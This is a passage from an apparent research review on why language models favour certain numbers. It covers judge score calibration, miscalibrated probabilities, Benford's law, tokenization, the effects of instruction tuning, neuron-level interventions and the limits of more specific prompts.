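Here P(y) is the probability that the judge gives the text a score of y, U(y) is the equal share, and R(y) is the probability of y when the judge is asked for a random number. The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The exponent λ sets the strength of the correction. Asato and colleagues chose it from values between 0.1 and 1, using texts that people had already scored, so the method still needs some human marks.

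An invented example shows how it works for a scale of 1 to 5, with λ set to 1:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the random request | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Correction factor | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability when marking a text | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Probability after correction | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

In the random request, the judge returns 5 twice as often as it should, so the method halves the probability of 5 and then rescales the probabilities. The final mark, which is the probability-weighted average of the scores, drops from 4.3 to 3.75 in this example.

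Asato and colleagues tested the random request on its own and with the marking instructions in front of it, in case the preference depends on the task. They compared both versions with an older method, contextual calibration, which asks the judge to mark an empty input such as "N/A" and treats the result as the judge's preference. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100, for five open models.

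| What the judge marked | No correction | Random request | Random request with task | Empty input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | 34.4 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 36.8 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 61.9 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 68.1 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 56.3 | 58.1 | 61.7 | 62.8 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 13.0 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 15.6 |

The largest gain, on sentence similarity, comes mostly from Llama-3.1-8B, whose correlation rose from 7 to 47. A correlation of 7 means that its uncorrected marks were almost useless. The average for the other four models rose from about 75.5 to 77.6. The correction can also change the level of the marks more than their order. For summaries, the average squared error fell from 2.15 to 1.02, while the rank correlation improved by less than four points.

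### Is it the same preference in both tasks?

The method makes sense only if a judge favours the same numbers when marking as when choosing at random. In the helpfulness task, four of the five models gave most replies a 3, although the most common human score was 4. But the models seldom chose 3 when asked for random numbers, so the method raised the probability of 3 even more, as if they had underused it when marking.

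Adding the marking instructions to the random request also changed which numbers the models favoured, often by a lot. Asato and colleagues argue from this that the preference should be measured separately for each task, and the version with instructions did better on three of the four. But the change equally suggests that a model has no single preference to measure. Contextual calibration relies less on the assumption of a single preference, because the judge is still marking a text, even though the text is empty. It did better on two of the tasks.

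Asato and colleagues' results for the random requests are hard to reconcile with Ansari's. In their study, Llama-3.1-8B favoured the top of the scale and Gemma-2-9B favoured both ends. In Ansari's measurements, which included the same Llama model, the typical tuned model almost never chose an endpoint, even for the range 1 to 5. The two studies worded their requests differently, and some of Asato and colleagues' scales started at 0. Asato and colleagues also didn't report the valid mass, so the preferences they measured may describe only a small share of the models' replies. Nobody has checked whether these factors explain the conflicting results.

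### When the prompt states the odds

Models also favour some answers over others even when the prompt specifies exactly how likely each should be. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, describe a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. Someone draws a marble without looking, and the model has to complete a sentence giving its colour. Red should have a probability of 99/197, or 50.3 percent, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7 percent.

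Lovering and colleagues judge a model by whether its probabilities match those in the story, and their prompts told the tuned models to match them. GPT-4o falls short of this standard, though favouring red would be right if the aim were to guess the colour, because red is slightly more likely. The difference matters when many people ask the same question. In a thousand simulated draws, a model that matches the odds would produce about 503 red marbles, while GPT-4o would produce about 997.

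This one example can't show why GPT-4o chose red, because red was both the more common colour and the one mentioned second. To separate such causes, the researchers tested eleven colours in every possible order, with 100 pairs of numbers in which each colour was more common in half of the pairs. GPT-4o mostly chose the more common colour, so its main error was turning a slight majority into near certainty.

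In other models, the order and identity of the colour words could override the numbers. When the prompt mentioned purple before white, GPT-4o-mini favoured purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, even when white was far more common. When white came first, it chose the more common colour 99 times out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B tended to choose whichever colour came second. In one case with 51 purple items and 98 white ones, the open model Mixtral gave purple almost all the probability instead of the correct 34 percent.

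Lovering and colleagues measured the distance between each model's probabilities and the correct ones, so a perfect score is 0. The 12 tuned models scored between 0.30 and 0.55 on the colour problems. Always choosing the more common colour would score 0.47, and always giving it a probability of 70 percent would score 0.15, which is better than any model did.

Later models have the same problem. Kensho's follow-up, *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), ran 10,000 new examples on each of several newer models. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off, always chose the more common option, while GPT-4.1-mini almost always chose the one mentioned first. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found similar biases in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose "sun" over "moon" 98 percent of the time but seemed to favour the first word listed when given "cat" and "dog".

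### Why round here but not there?

Models round much less when they pick random numbers. The rounding index is about −0.23 for Ansari's typical tuned model on the range 1 to 100, compared with at least 0.87 for Ross and Lo's advisers without search. The two studies used different models, and neither tested a single model on both kinds of number. One model can probably show both habits, though, since each appears in models from several companies.

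One possible explanation is that round numbers mean different things in the two settings. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises research showing that speakers may say 50 for 47 when the exact figure is unimportant or unknown, and that listeners take 50 as approximate but 52 as precise. A model trained on such writing could learn that a round number suits an uncertain estimate. When the request is for a random number, however, a round answer would look deliberately chosen.

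We can extend Griffiths and Tenenbaum's account of how people judge randomness to the range 1 to 100, counting multiples of 10 among the simple patterns. The number 50 is one of 10 multiples of 10, one of 20 multiples of 5, one of 50 even numbers and one of 100 numbers in the range, which gives it a score of 1/10 + 1/20 + 1/50 + 1/100, or 0.18. The number 47 fits none of the patterns, so its score is 1/100. A process that follows simple patterns would produce 50 eighteen times as often as 47, so 47 looks much more random.

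All of this is conjecture, and one of Ansari's results counts against the simplest version of it. If models learned to avoid round numbers just from reading what people write, base models should avoid them too, but they give multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict. For the explanation to hold, instruction tuning would have to bring the habit out. The nearest thing to a test is Asato and colleagues' finding that the same model favoured different numbers when the same request for a random number came after marking instructions. Their scales were too short to show whether the model would also have started to round.

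## Where do these preferences come from?

A preference for certain numbers could come from the text a model learned from, from the way numbers split into tokens, or from instruction tuning. The best test would be to change one of these, train the model again and see whether the preference changes. Retraining a large model is expensive, so most researchers compare existing models or alter a finished model and measure the effect. Altering a finished model can show which of its parts affect a choice, but not how they came to do so.

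### Digit frequencies in the training text

In many collections of real-world numbers, such as financial records and population counts, more numbers start with a small digit than with a large one. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed in 1881 that the early pages of logarithm tables, which cover numbers starting with 1, were the most worn. The physicist Frank Benford confirmed the pattern in more than 20 data sets in 1938, and it now bears his name. Under Benford's law, the probability that a number starts with the digit d is

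P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This gives 30.1 percent for 1, 17.6 percent for 2 and only 4.6 percent for 9. Steady growth can produce this pattern. A town of 1,000 people has to double before its population starts with a 2, but a town of 9,000 has to grow by only about 11 percent before its population starts with a 1.

In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) asked whether models learn this imbalance from text and whether it leads them to wrong answers. They first counted digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text for the OLMo 2 models, and found that the frequencies closely followed Benford's law.

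A model may write many small digits because the correct answers contain many, not because it is biased. To rule this out, the researchers assembled seven kinds of arithmetic problem, with more than 1,000 examples of each, in which the digits 0 to 9 appear equally often in the correct answers. The problems include sums, divisions, simple equations and sequences to continue. An unbiased model would write each digit about 10 percent of the time.

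The open models that Shao and colleagues tested wrote too many small digits, especially 1. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12 percent of the digits, while 8 and 9 were much too rare. The researchers then recorded the first incorrect digit in each wrong answer. Small values were even more common among these digits, which closely followed Benford's law. This suggests that models fall back on common digits when they are unsure. But the benchmark balances digits over all the answers together, and perhaps not at each position. Products tend to start with small digits anyway, so a model that had learned to guess a plausible first digit might make the same mistakes.

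To find where the bias arises inside a model, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts intermediate results into token probabilities as if the calculation ended there. A model processes each token through a stack of layers, each with an attention part that brings in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward part that works only on the current position. In examples where 1 and a larger digit were equally likely partway through the stack, 1 gained more in the remaining layers. In the last layers, the preference followed the output of the feed-forward parts much more closely than that of the attention parts.

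A feed-forward part is made up of neurons, each of which makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. Shao and colleagues ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly a neuron promotes it, then gave each digit a score:

score(i) = (sum of the ranks of all ten digits) / (rank of digit i)

Digits nearer the top of the ranking get higher scores. Combined over a whole model, these scores had a correlation of 0.949 with the digits' frequencies in the training text. With only ten digits, any two quantities that fall fairly steadily as the digits get larger will correlate strongly, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

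The researchers also switched off the 0.01 percent of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the most corrected answers. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Task | Share of digit 1, before | Share of digit 1, after | Problems newly right | Change in accuracy (points) | Problems newly wrong |
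|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a function | 16.5% | 14.9% | 3.5% | +1.2 | 2.3% |
| Linear equation | 15.9% | 14.1% | 5.1% | +0.7 | 4.4% |
| Nearest whole-number root | 16.3% | 13.5% | 5.0% | −0.8 | 5.8% |
| Next term of a sequence | 14.1% | 12.4% | 4.7% | +1.3 | 3.4% |

The neurons clearly affect how often the model writes 1. The evidence that they cause many of its errors is weaker, because switching them off spoiled almost as many answers as it corrected. Across the four models and four tasks, accuracy rose by an average of only 0.16 points. Shao and colleagues regard the corrected answers as causal evidence that the bias leads to errors. They make no causal claim about the training text, because testing one would require training models on text with different digit frequencies.

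Even if Benford's law shapes what models write, it explains little about their favourite numbers. It fits the popularity of 14 and 17, which start with 1, but not that of 7, 42 or 73, and tuned models almost never give 1 as a random number. It also cannot explain rounding, which concerns the last digit. If two-digit numbers follow Benford's law, the last digit is 0 or 5 about 21.6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if all last digits are equally likely. That would give a rounding index of 0.02, whereas the models in the investment study scored at least 0.87 without search.

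The frequency of whole numbers is a better candidate. People write 50 far more often than 47, so a model may learn that 50 is more likely. In *Beyond 0–100*, a revised version of *Rescaling confidence*, Dai and Wang (2026) suggest that the frequency of number tokens in training text helps explain why models state their confidence in round numbers. They found that models still favored round numbers on irregular scales such as 0 to 73. This fits their suggestion but doesn't test it, because models would do the same if they had learned that people round when they estimate.

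### How numbers are written and split into tokens

Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* (2026), trained models from scratch on an artificial language made up only of the numbers from zero to two million, written out in English words. Each word is one token, and the vocabulary has 37 tokens. The models had only 6.3 million parameters, and most saw only a tenth of the numbers in training. Because the researchers chose how common each number was, they knew exactly what a model should have learned.

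When Ranga and colleagues drew the training numbers evenly, the model's probabilities were close to even overall, but it gave too much probability to the numbers from "one" to "ten" and to the multiples of ten. The excess was largest for "one", and "one hundred" also stood out from the other multiples of ten. All of these often occur inside longer numbers, as "forty" does in "three thousand and forty" and "forty seven thousand". The researchers conclude that when a number often appears inside longer ones in training, the model gives it too much probability as a complete number. The excess remained when they trained a model on every number in the range.

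This is good causal evidence for a tiny model, because no complete number was more common than any other in the training data. Multiples of ten were among the favourites, but this apparent rounding depends on writing numbers in words. "Forty" gains because "forty one" to "forty nine" also start with it. In digits, 41 to 49 don't start with 40, and 40 occurs inside longer numbers such as 140 and 400 only as often as 47 occurs inside numbers such as 147 and 470. A similar bias in a model that writes digits would favour single digits such as 1, which tuned models almost never choose.

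A second experiment is more useful for understanding round numbers. Ranga and colleagues made the numbers' frequencies rise and fall in a regular wave. When the wave repeated every ten numbers, the model learned it almost perfectly, because the last word of a number shows where it falls in the cycle. The wording of a number doesn't show whether it is divisible by three, and when the wave repeated every three numbers, the model failed to learn it and gave neighbouring numbers roughly equal probabilities.

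Roundness is just as easy to see in digits, because every multiple of ten ends in 0. A model could therefore learn to favour or avoid round numbers without doing any arithmetic, if its training encouraged this. Arithmetic is also less necessary for small ranges, since a large model could memorise which numbers up to 100 are divisible by three.

Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo have tokens for numbers of several digits, while Qwen3 writes one digit at a time. Ansari found that tuning concentrates a model's choices in fifteen pairs of models, which include both kinds, so neither way of splitting numbers is necessary for the effect. The split could still influence which number a model favours. Testing that would require two models that differ only in how they split numbers.

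### Which part of instruction tuning matters?

Comparing base and tuned models gives stronger evidence than a correlation with the training text. The two models in each pair were first trained on the same text and split numbers into tokens in the same way, so neither that text nor the splitting can explain the difference between them. But "tuning" covers several methods, and researchers have disagreed about which one causes the difference.

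The disagreement began with a 2022 online post about an OpenAI model called text-davinci-002. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 100, the model strongly favoured 97. The post called this kind of concentration mode collapse and linked it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. A later correction to the post explained that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning instead of RLHF, so the model had learned to imitate example answers. The examples were samples that people had rated highly.

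A reply from the research company Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried the same prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the preference for 97 disappeared. The reply also compared models on several prompts by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly, and found no consistent difference between base and tuned models. In one early result, the base model spread its probability least evenly, but readers pointed out that the comparison used the wrong base model, and the result did not hold with the right one.

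The reply offers a theoretical reason why RLHF might preserve variety. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities, and ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't. We can work out what this penalty does in an ideal case. If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, the new probability of a number n is

P(n) ∝ P₀(n) × exp(r(n)/β)

Here P₀(n) is the original probability, r(n) is the reward for answering n, and β is the strength of the penalty. If every number has the same reward, the probabilities don't change. But suppose β is 0.1 and raters find 47 slightly more convincing than 50 as a random number, so its reward is 0.3 higher. The odds of 47 against 50 then rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. The penalty preserves variety only when the rewards are nearly equal or the penalty is strong. Whether raters had such a preference is unknown,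 but a slight one could turn a fairly even base model into one that avoids round numbers.

One reader of the reply objected that entropy measured one token at a time can miss sameness in longer texts. A model's wording could vary a lot even if every story ended with a wedding. This matters less for numbers, which take only a few tokens. A more serious problem is that OpenAI's later report on GPT-4 did find more concentrated probabilities after RLHF. The reply acknowledges this and concludes only that there is no strong argument for why RLHF should cause more mode collapse than other fine-tuning. The comparison can't go much further because OpenAI had published few details of how it trained these models.

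Better evidence comes from the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, whose developers released it at several stages of tuning. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how confidently each version predicted the next token in its own text and in text by other models. The base model was about equally confident in both. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was more confident in its own text, but only when that text appeared as the assistant's reply in a chat. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, extended the effect to text outside the assistant's reply. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then increased the effect further.

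Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation were therefore enough to make OLMo-3 unusually confident in its own writing, which fits the view in the reply that RLHF isn't a special cause. Asvin G. and Lindsey didn't ask these versions for numbers, though, so it isn't known at which stage OLMo-3 began to favour particular numbers.

### Choosing before the answer starts

Asvin G. and Lindsey also studied underspecified prompts. They gave the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B eight requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. For every request, the tuned version named fewer topics and repeated its most common topic more often, much as tuned models do with numbers.

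These counts don't show whether the model settles on a topic while reading the request or only as it writes the first word. To find out, the researchers began the reply themselves, with words such as "Haggis is", and let the model continue. If the request was to describe haggis, the tuned model continued with high confidence. If the request was to think of any food, it was less confident over the next few hundred tokens, even though haggis is a valid answer. The base model was instead more confident after the open request. The tuned model's lower confidence fits the idea that it had already settled on another food, but it could also mean that haggis was an unlikely choice.

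A further experiment changed what the model had stored about the request. As a model reads, it stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which attention uses when processing later tokens. The researchers let the model answer an open request freely, then replaced the stored keys and values for that request with those from a request for a specific topic. When they asked whether someone else had written the start of its answer, the model wrongly said yes. This worked for all eight topics, at least when they made the swap at the right moment. The reverse also worked in five topics where the model had correctly detected an opening it hadn't written. It no longer detected the opening after the researchers replaced the stored request with one for that topic.

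The model therefore seems to compare its answer with something it stored while reading the request. This supports the idea that the model chooses early, though it doesn't prove that it always does. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested topics, not numbers. If a reply is only a number, an early choice makes little difference, because the model has to produce the number straight away. It could matter more when a reply starts with a phrase like "Sure, let me think", since the model may have settled on a number before writing it.

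### How editing one neuron turns 17 into 15

Numbers with several digits show more clearly how a model carries a choice forward. Qwen3-4B starts both 17 and 15 with 1, so the two answers differ only in the second digit. Huang and Liu used the nearly tied prompt described earlier, which the model normally answers with 17, and slightly increased the activity of one feed-forward neuron just before the answer. The model still wrote 1. They removed the edit before the model processed that 1, so the text so far was the same as without the edit, but the next digit was 5 instead of 7.

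This can happen because the edit changed the stored keys and values for the last token before the answer, in the layers after the neuron. When the model then processed the 1, its attention used the altered keys and values. The edit reduced the probability of 7 coming next from about 1.48 times that of 5 to 0.97 times.

To check this, Huang and Liu copied all the altered keys and values into a run without the edit, and the answer changed to 15. Copying only those from layers 32 and 33 produced about 68 percent of the shift, which wasn't enough to change the answer. They then looked for the attention heads (units that each read earlier tokens separately) that used this information. One of the 32 heads in layer 33 accounted for about 36 percent of the original shift. Resetting that head in the edited run changed the answer back to 17, but so did resetting the other 31 heads together. The choice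 between 7 and 5 therefore doesn't depend on a single path through the network.

The edit changed the answer only because 7 and 5 were so close in probability. With a second wording of the request, 7 was about 56,000 times as likely as 5 before the edit. A slightly larger edit to the same neuron reduced the ratio to about 39,000, and the answer remained 17.

Switching the neuron off had a much larger effect when the range was 1 to 40. Huang and Liu wrote 20 new wordings of the request, 16 of which met their conditions for Qwen3-4B, and sampled 32 replies to each. The share of replies that were 17 rose from 0.02 to 0.77. In two related models, switching off a neuron selected separately for each raised the share from 0.00 to 0.69 and from 0.15 to 0.95. They also switched off 100 other neurons one at a time, and none raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.003. These neurons had output weights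 of similar size but may have been less active, so switching them off may have removed less.

Switching this neuron off made 17 more common, so its normal activity must work against 17 for the range 1 to 40, and it would be wrong to call it a neuron for 17. Huang and Liu also selected it partly because switching it off raised the probability of 17 the most for that range. The tests with new wordings show that the effect doesn't depend on phrasing, but they don't show that it holds for other ranges. In one of the related models, switching off the chosen neuron raised the probability of 17 by 0.28 for the range 1 to 35, by 0.03 for 1 to 38, and not at all for 1 to 45.

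The neuron also accounts for little of how the model normally responds to different instructions. Huang and Liu compared ordinary requests with requests for every number to be equally likely. The two kinds of request produced very different probabilities. They then recorded the neuron's activity under one kind and inserted it while the model processed the other. On their measure, this moved the probabilities less than 2 percent of the way towards those of the request it was recorded under, in all three models. In a similar test with requests for a random number, replacing the model's whole internal state at the neuron's layer moved them 42 percent of the way in Qwen3-4B and 35 percent in Qwen3-8B. The information that normally shapes the choice must be spread across many neurons.

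Formatting can matter more than the words of the request. When Huang and Liu added an empty block where the model would normally write its reasoning, the average probability of 17 rose from 0.284 to 0.854 across six questions about the range 1 to 30.

Huang and Liu state that their results "do not establish the origin or a complete circuit of natural numerical preference". Their experiments show how changing the model's internals can alter its choice, but the model already preferred 17 before they changed anything, and they do not explain how training produced that preference.

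### Why one cause can't explain both habits

Of the causes above, only instruction tuning has been shown to change which numbers large models favour. Digit frequencies have so far only been correlated with these preferences, and the preference for numbers that occur inside others has been shown only in very small models. Tuned models round their estimates but avoid round numbers when they choose at random, so tuning can't simply make round numbers more or less likely in every task.

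The frequency of whole numbers has the same problem as an explanation. If models favoured 50 only because it is common in text, they should also pick it often as a random number. There is slight evidence of this in Ansari's base models, where 50 was the most common favourite for the range 1 to 100, though in only 4 of 16 cases. But those models picked multiples of ten as a group no more often than chance would predict, and tuned models almost never picked them.

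For the range 1 to 30, the base model's favourite number remained the favourite after tuning in only three of Ansari's fifteen pairs. Tuning must therefore change the order of the numbers as well as how strongly a model favours the top ones. If it only exaggerated the base model's preferences, as a lower temperature would, the favourite should have stayed the same.

Concentration on a few numbers could still produce some of the apparent avoidance of round numbers. Suppose that each of a hundred models always gave a single number, picked for it by a fair draw from 1 to 100. About 91 of them would never give a multiple of ten below 100, so the typical model would seem to avoid these numbers completely. Ansari's tuned models are less extreme, and their typical distance from an even spread, 0.842, matches that of a model choosing evenly among 16 of the 100 numbers. If each model's 16 numbers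 were picked by a fair draw, about four models in five would have at least one multiple of ten below 100. Concentration alone is therefore unlikely to explain all of the avoidance, but it may explain more than this calculation implies, because real models favour a few numbers more heavily than the calculation assumes.

An explanation of both habits has to take into account the kind of question. The earlier suggestion was that a round number suits an estimate but makes a random choice look planned. This fits the results, but it relies on tuning to bring out the habit in random choices, and Ansari did not test how tuning might do that. The part about estimates is also uncertain. Ross and Lo call rounding "deeply ingrained" because it persisted when models had to search the web, but they tested only tuned models, so their results can't show whether the habit was there before tuning.

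Tuned models don't always avoid multiples of five when they have a free choice, either. Huang and Liu tried twelve more wordings of the 1-to-30 request on Qwen3-4B, none of which used the word "random". Nine produced a number within the length limit. The model answered 15 five times, and 5, 17, 23 and 25 once each, so seven answers were multiples of five, though none was a multiple of ten. Nine answers from one model can't show that the word "random" makes the difference. A direct test would ask the base and tuned versions of the same model for both an estimate and a random number, each from 1 to 100.

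## Can a more specific prompt remove the bias in principle?

A model can favour 17 over 20 only if both are acceptable, as they are when someone asks for a number between 1 and 30. If someone asks how many days April has, the only acceptable answer is 30. This suggests that we could remove the biases described so far by adding detail to the prompt until only one number fits.

A prompt that leaves only one acceptable answer removes the bias by definition, because a built-in preference is a preference among acceptable answers. But the writer needs enough information to rule out the other answers, and the model has to use that information correctly. How far this is possible depends on what the writer adds: facts that determine the answer, limits on which numbers are acceptable, a rule for choosing among them, or a ban on a habit such as rounding.

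### How much information the prompt must supply

Information theory measures a choice in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. Picking one of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 takes log₂(101), or 6.66 bits. Adding "between 70 and 75" to the prompt leaves six numbers, and picking one of them takes log₂(6), or 2.58 bits. The added phrase supplies about 4.07 bits, and the model's bias can still determine the remaining 2.58.

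A prompt that leaves only one acceptable number supplies all 6.66 bits. It can state the number or give enough information to work it out, as "What is 8 times 9?" does for 72. For many requests, neither is possible. People who ask how likely rain is don't know the answer, so they can't write a prompt that rules out every figure except, say, 71. They could instead supply data and a method, such as "report the share of the days listed below on which it rained", but the model would then be calculating a figure from weather records rather than forecasting.

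### Facts that determine the answer

Models' answers are wrong more often when a question leaves out a needed fact. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open models 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one that left out the person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7 percent of the incomplete questions. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0 percent of the time, compared with 39.1 percent for the complete questions.

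Each question appeared in a complete and an incomplete version, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the gap. A model answered both versions in 469 cases. In 97 of these, it was right only when the question was complete, and in 20 only when it was incomplete. Users would seldom have known that the model was guessing, since only 5.7 percent of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) found a similar weakness in older models, which showed little uncertainty when they interpreted sentences that left something open.

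The 39.1 percent error rate shows that a prompt can determine the answer without enabling the model to find it, because nearly all the complete questions had a single correct answer. (Fourteen referred to answer options that the models never saw.) Dai and Fan's counting prompts also had one correct answer each, yet the models' large errors still clustered on round numbers. So rounding can appear even when the prompt is complete, if the model is unsure of the answer.

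### Limits on which numbers are acceptable

The simplest way to think of a limit is as a filter that removes some numbers and keeps the rest in the same proportions. Suppose a model chooses a random number from 13 to 17 with the invented probabilities below, and the user then adds "but not 17". The filter would remove 17 and double the other probabilities so they add up to 1.

| Number | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
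|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the limit | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Probability after a pure filter | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Excluding the favourite leaves 14 three times as likely as 13, as it was before. The runner-up becomes the new favourite, and the total variation distance from an even spread falls only from 0.40 to 0.35. If limits worked this way, they would remove a preference only when they left a single number.

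Choice theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) defines it for model probabilities as a ratio P(A)/P(B) that does not depend on the other options. People often violate it. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The commuter might still drive half the time and split the other half evenly between the two buses. The odds of driving rather than taking the red bus would then change from 1:1 to 2:1, although neither option has changed.

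Language models violate it too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested six rules of consistent choice and found that models followed this one least well. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about how important family is. With all the options listed, a model might give "very important" 84 percent and "not very important" 7 percent. Removing the rarely chosen option "not at all important" could change these to 75 and 15 percent. The odds between the two would fall from 12:1 to 5:1, whereas a filter would have left them unchanged.

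Number ranges aren't pure filters either. In Ansari's results, 17 was the most common favourite for the range 1 to 30 but seldom the favourite for 1 to 20. If the smaller range had only filtered out the numbers above 20, 17 would have kept its lead. Narrowing the range from 1 to 100 down to 1 to 5 supplies about 4.3 bits of information, but it didn't make tuned models choose more evenly. Their typical distance from an even spread, as a share of the largest possible value, was 0.851 for 1 to 100 and 0.850 for 1 to 5.

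Rewording a request can change the odds even when the new wording excludes no numbers. The request that Huang and Liu studied, in which 17 and 15 were nearly tied, was one of eighteen wordings for the range 1 to 30. In a typical wording, one of those two numbers was hundreds of millions of times as likely as the other. Adding a limit also adds words and numbers to the request, so the limit's effect can't be worked out from the numbers it excludes and has to be measured.

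A prompt can remove rounding bias without changing any answers by asking for rounded numbers. If it says "to the nearest 5", the only acceptable answers from 0 to 100 are the 21 multiples of five, so a model that always rounds is doing what the user asked. This suits a rough forecast but not a ranking, because items with the same rounded score would still be tied.

### A rule for choosing

A rule can state how often each answer should appear. "Choose so that every number from 1 to 30 is equally likely" asks for an even spread, but any of the thirty numbers is still acceptable in a single reply. The instruction alone doesn't ensure an even spread, because the model would also have to give each number the same probability.

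A rule can also specify a procedure, such as "use the last two digits of the order number". If the order number is in the prompt, only one answer is correct, and the model's bias toward certain numbers should not affect it. The answers will be only as evenly spread as the last two digits of the order numbers.

Ansari recommends two mechanical fixes, but only one removes the preference. When a model's probabilities are visible, Ansari suggests rescaling them over the valid numbers and drawing from the result. This is the pure filter described above. It guarantees a valid number, but the tuned gemma-3-4b, for example, would still return 17 nearly every time.

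The other fix is to pick the number with an ordinary random number generator and give it to the model. This works because the model no longer makes the choice. For the range 1 to 30, the generator supplies all 4.91 bits of randomness, and the model only has to copy the number into its reply.

### A ban on a habit

A ban on certain numbers tells the model which answers to avoid, but not how to choose a better one. "Do not give a multiple of five" rules out 21 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, which supplies only about 0.34 bits of information. If a model answered 70 because the evidence couldn't separate 68 from 72, forcing it to say 71 doesn't make the answer better informed. If the right answer is 70, the ban prevents the model from giving it. "Do not round" still permits 70 when that is the best estimate, but a user can't tell from one reply whether the model followed the instruction.

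Models also break bans, and they do so most often when the banned answer is the one they would otherwise give. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) wrote 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told the small model Qwen2.5-7B not to use that word. Rana measured P₀, the probability of the word without the ban, and fitted this curve to 40,000 replies:

P(violation) = 1/(1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

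The predicted violation rate rises from about 5 percent when P₀ is near 0 to about 45 percent when it is near 1. The ban made the banned word more likely in 27 percent of the prompts where the model's most probable reply still contained that word.

These figures come from one model and concern words, not numbers. Avoiding round numbers is probably easier, because Rana banned the only natural answer, whereas a ban on multiples of five leaves 80 alternatives. But if the same pattern applies to numbers, bans will be least reliable for the models that round most.

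### Does more detail help in practice?

Clearer instructions can make a model's answers much more stable. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that described the task and listed the possible answers, using small open models. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 percent across the minimal prompts but by only 2 to 3 percent across the clearer ones. They conclude that much of the sensitivity to wording in earlier research came from underspecified prompts.

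Some of that sensitivity came from how researchers read the answers. In text classification, models given minimal prompts often assigned every valid label a probability below one in 100,000, so researchers were comparing labels that the model would almost never write. Clearer instructions didn't always help, and on one set of news articles every model did worse with them. Adding two worked examples for each category improved results more consistently.

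Stable answers can also be biased. On the multiple-choice questions, the clearer prompts raised average accuracy by only about 3 percent, far less than they reduced the variation. The gap between these two effects could be even larger for numerical answers. A model that answers 70 to every version of a question is perfectly stable, but its answers may all be too high or all too low.

Although models often satisfy requirements nobody has stated, Yang and colleagues found that leaving a requirement out reduced how often models met it by 22.6 percent on average. Models were better at guessing requirements about format than ones that applied only in certain situations. After a model update, accuracy fell by more than 20 percent for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One version of GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely than the version released three months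 earlier to make its output easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. A user who relies on a model's default precision could see it change in the same way.

However, models can perform worse when a prompt tries to specify everything. Yang and colleagues found that models met 98.7 percent of requirements when each was given alone. With 19 in the same prompt, the figure fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3. A few requirements conflicted, but many of the largest drops involved no obvious conflict. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) found a milder effect in narrative writing by 20 models. The average quality score rose from 3.70 to 3.80 as the prompts became moderately specific, then fell to 3.64 for the most specific ones.

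Newer models still often fail when given many demanding instructions at once. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on constraints that a program could check, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. With seven constraints, even the best model, GPT-5.5, met all of them less than half the time. Failures were nearly independent, so a model that meets each constraint 90 percent of the time would meet all seven only about 48 percent of the time (0.9⁷).

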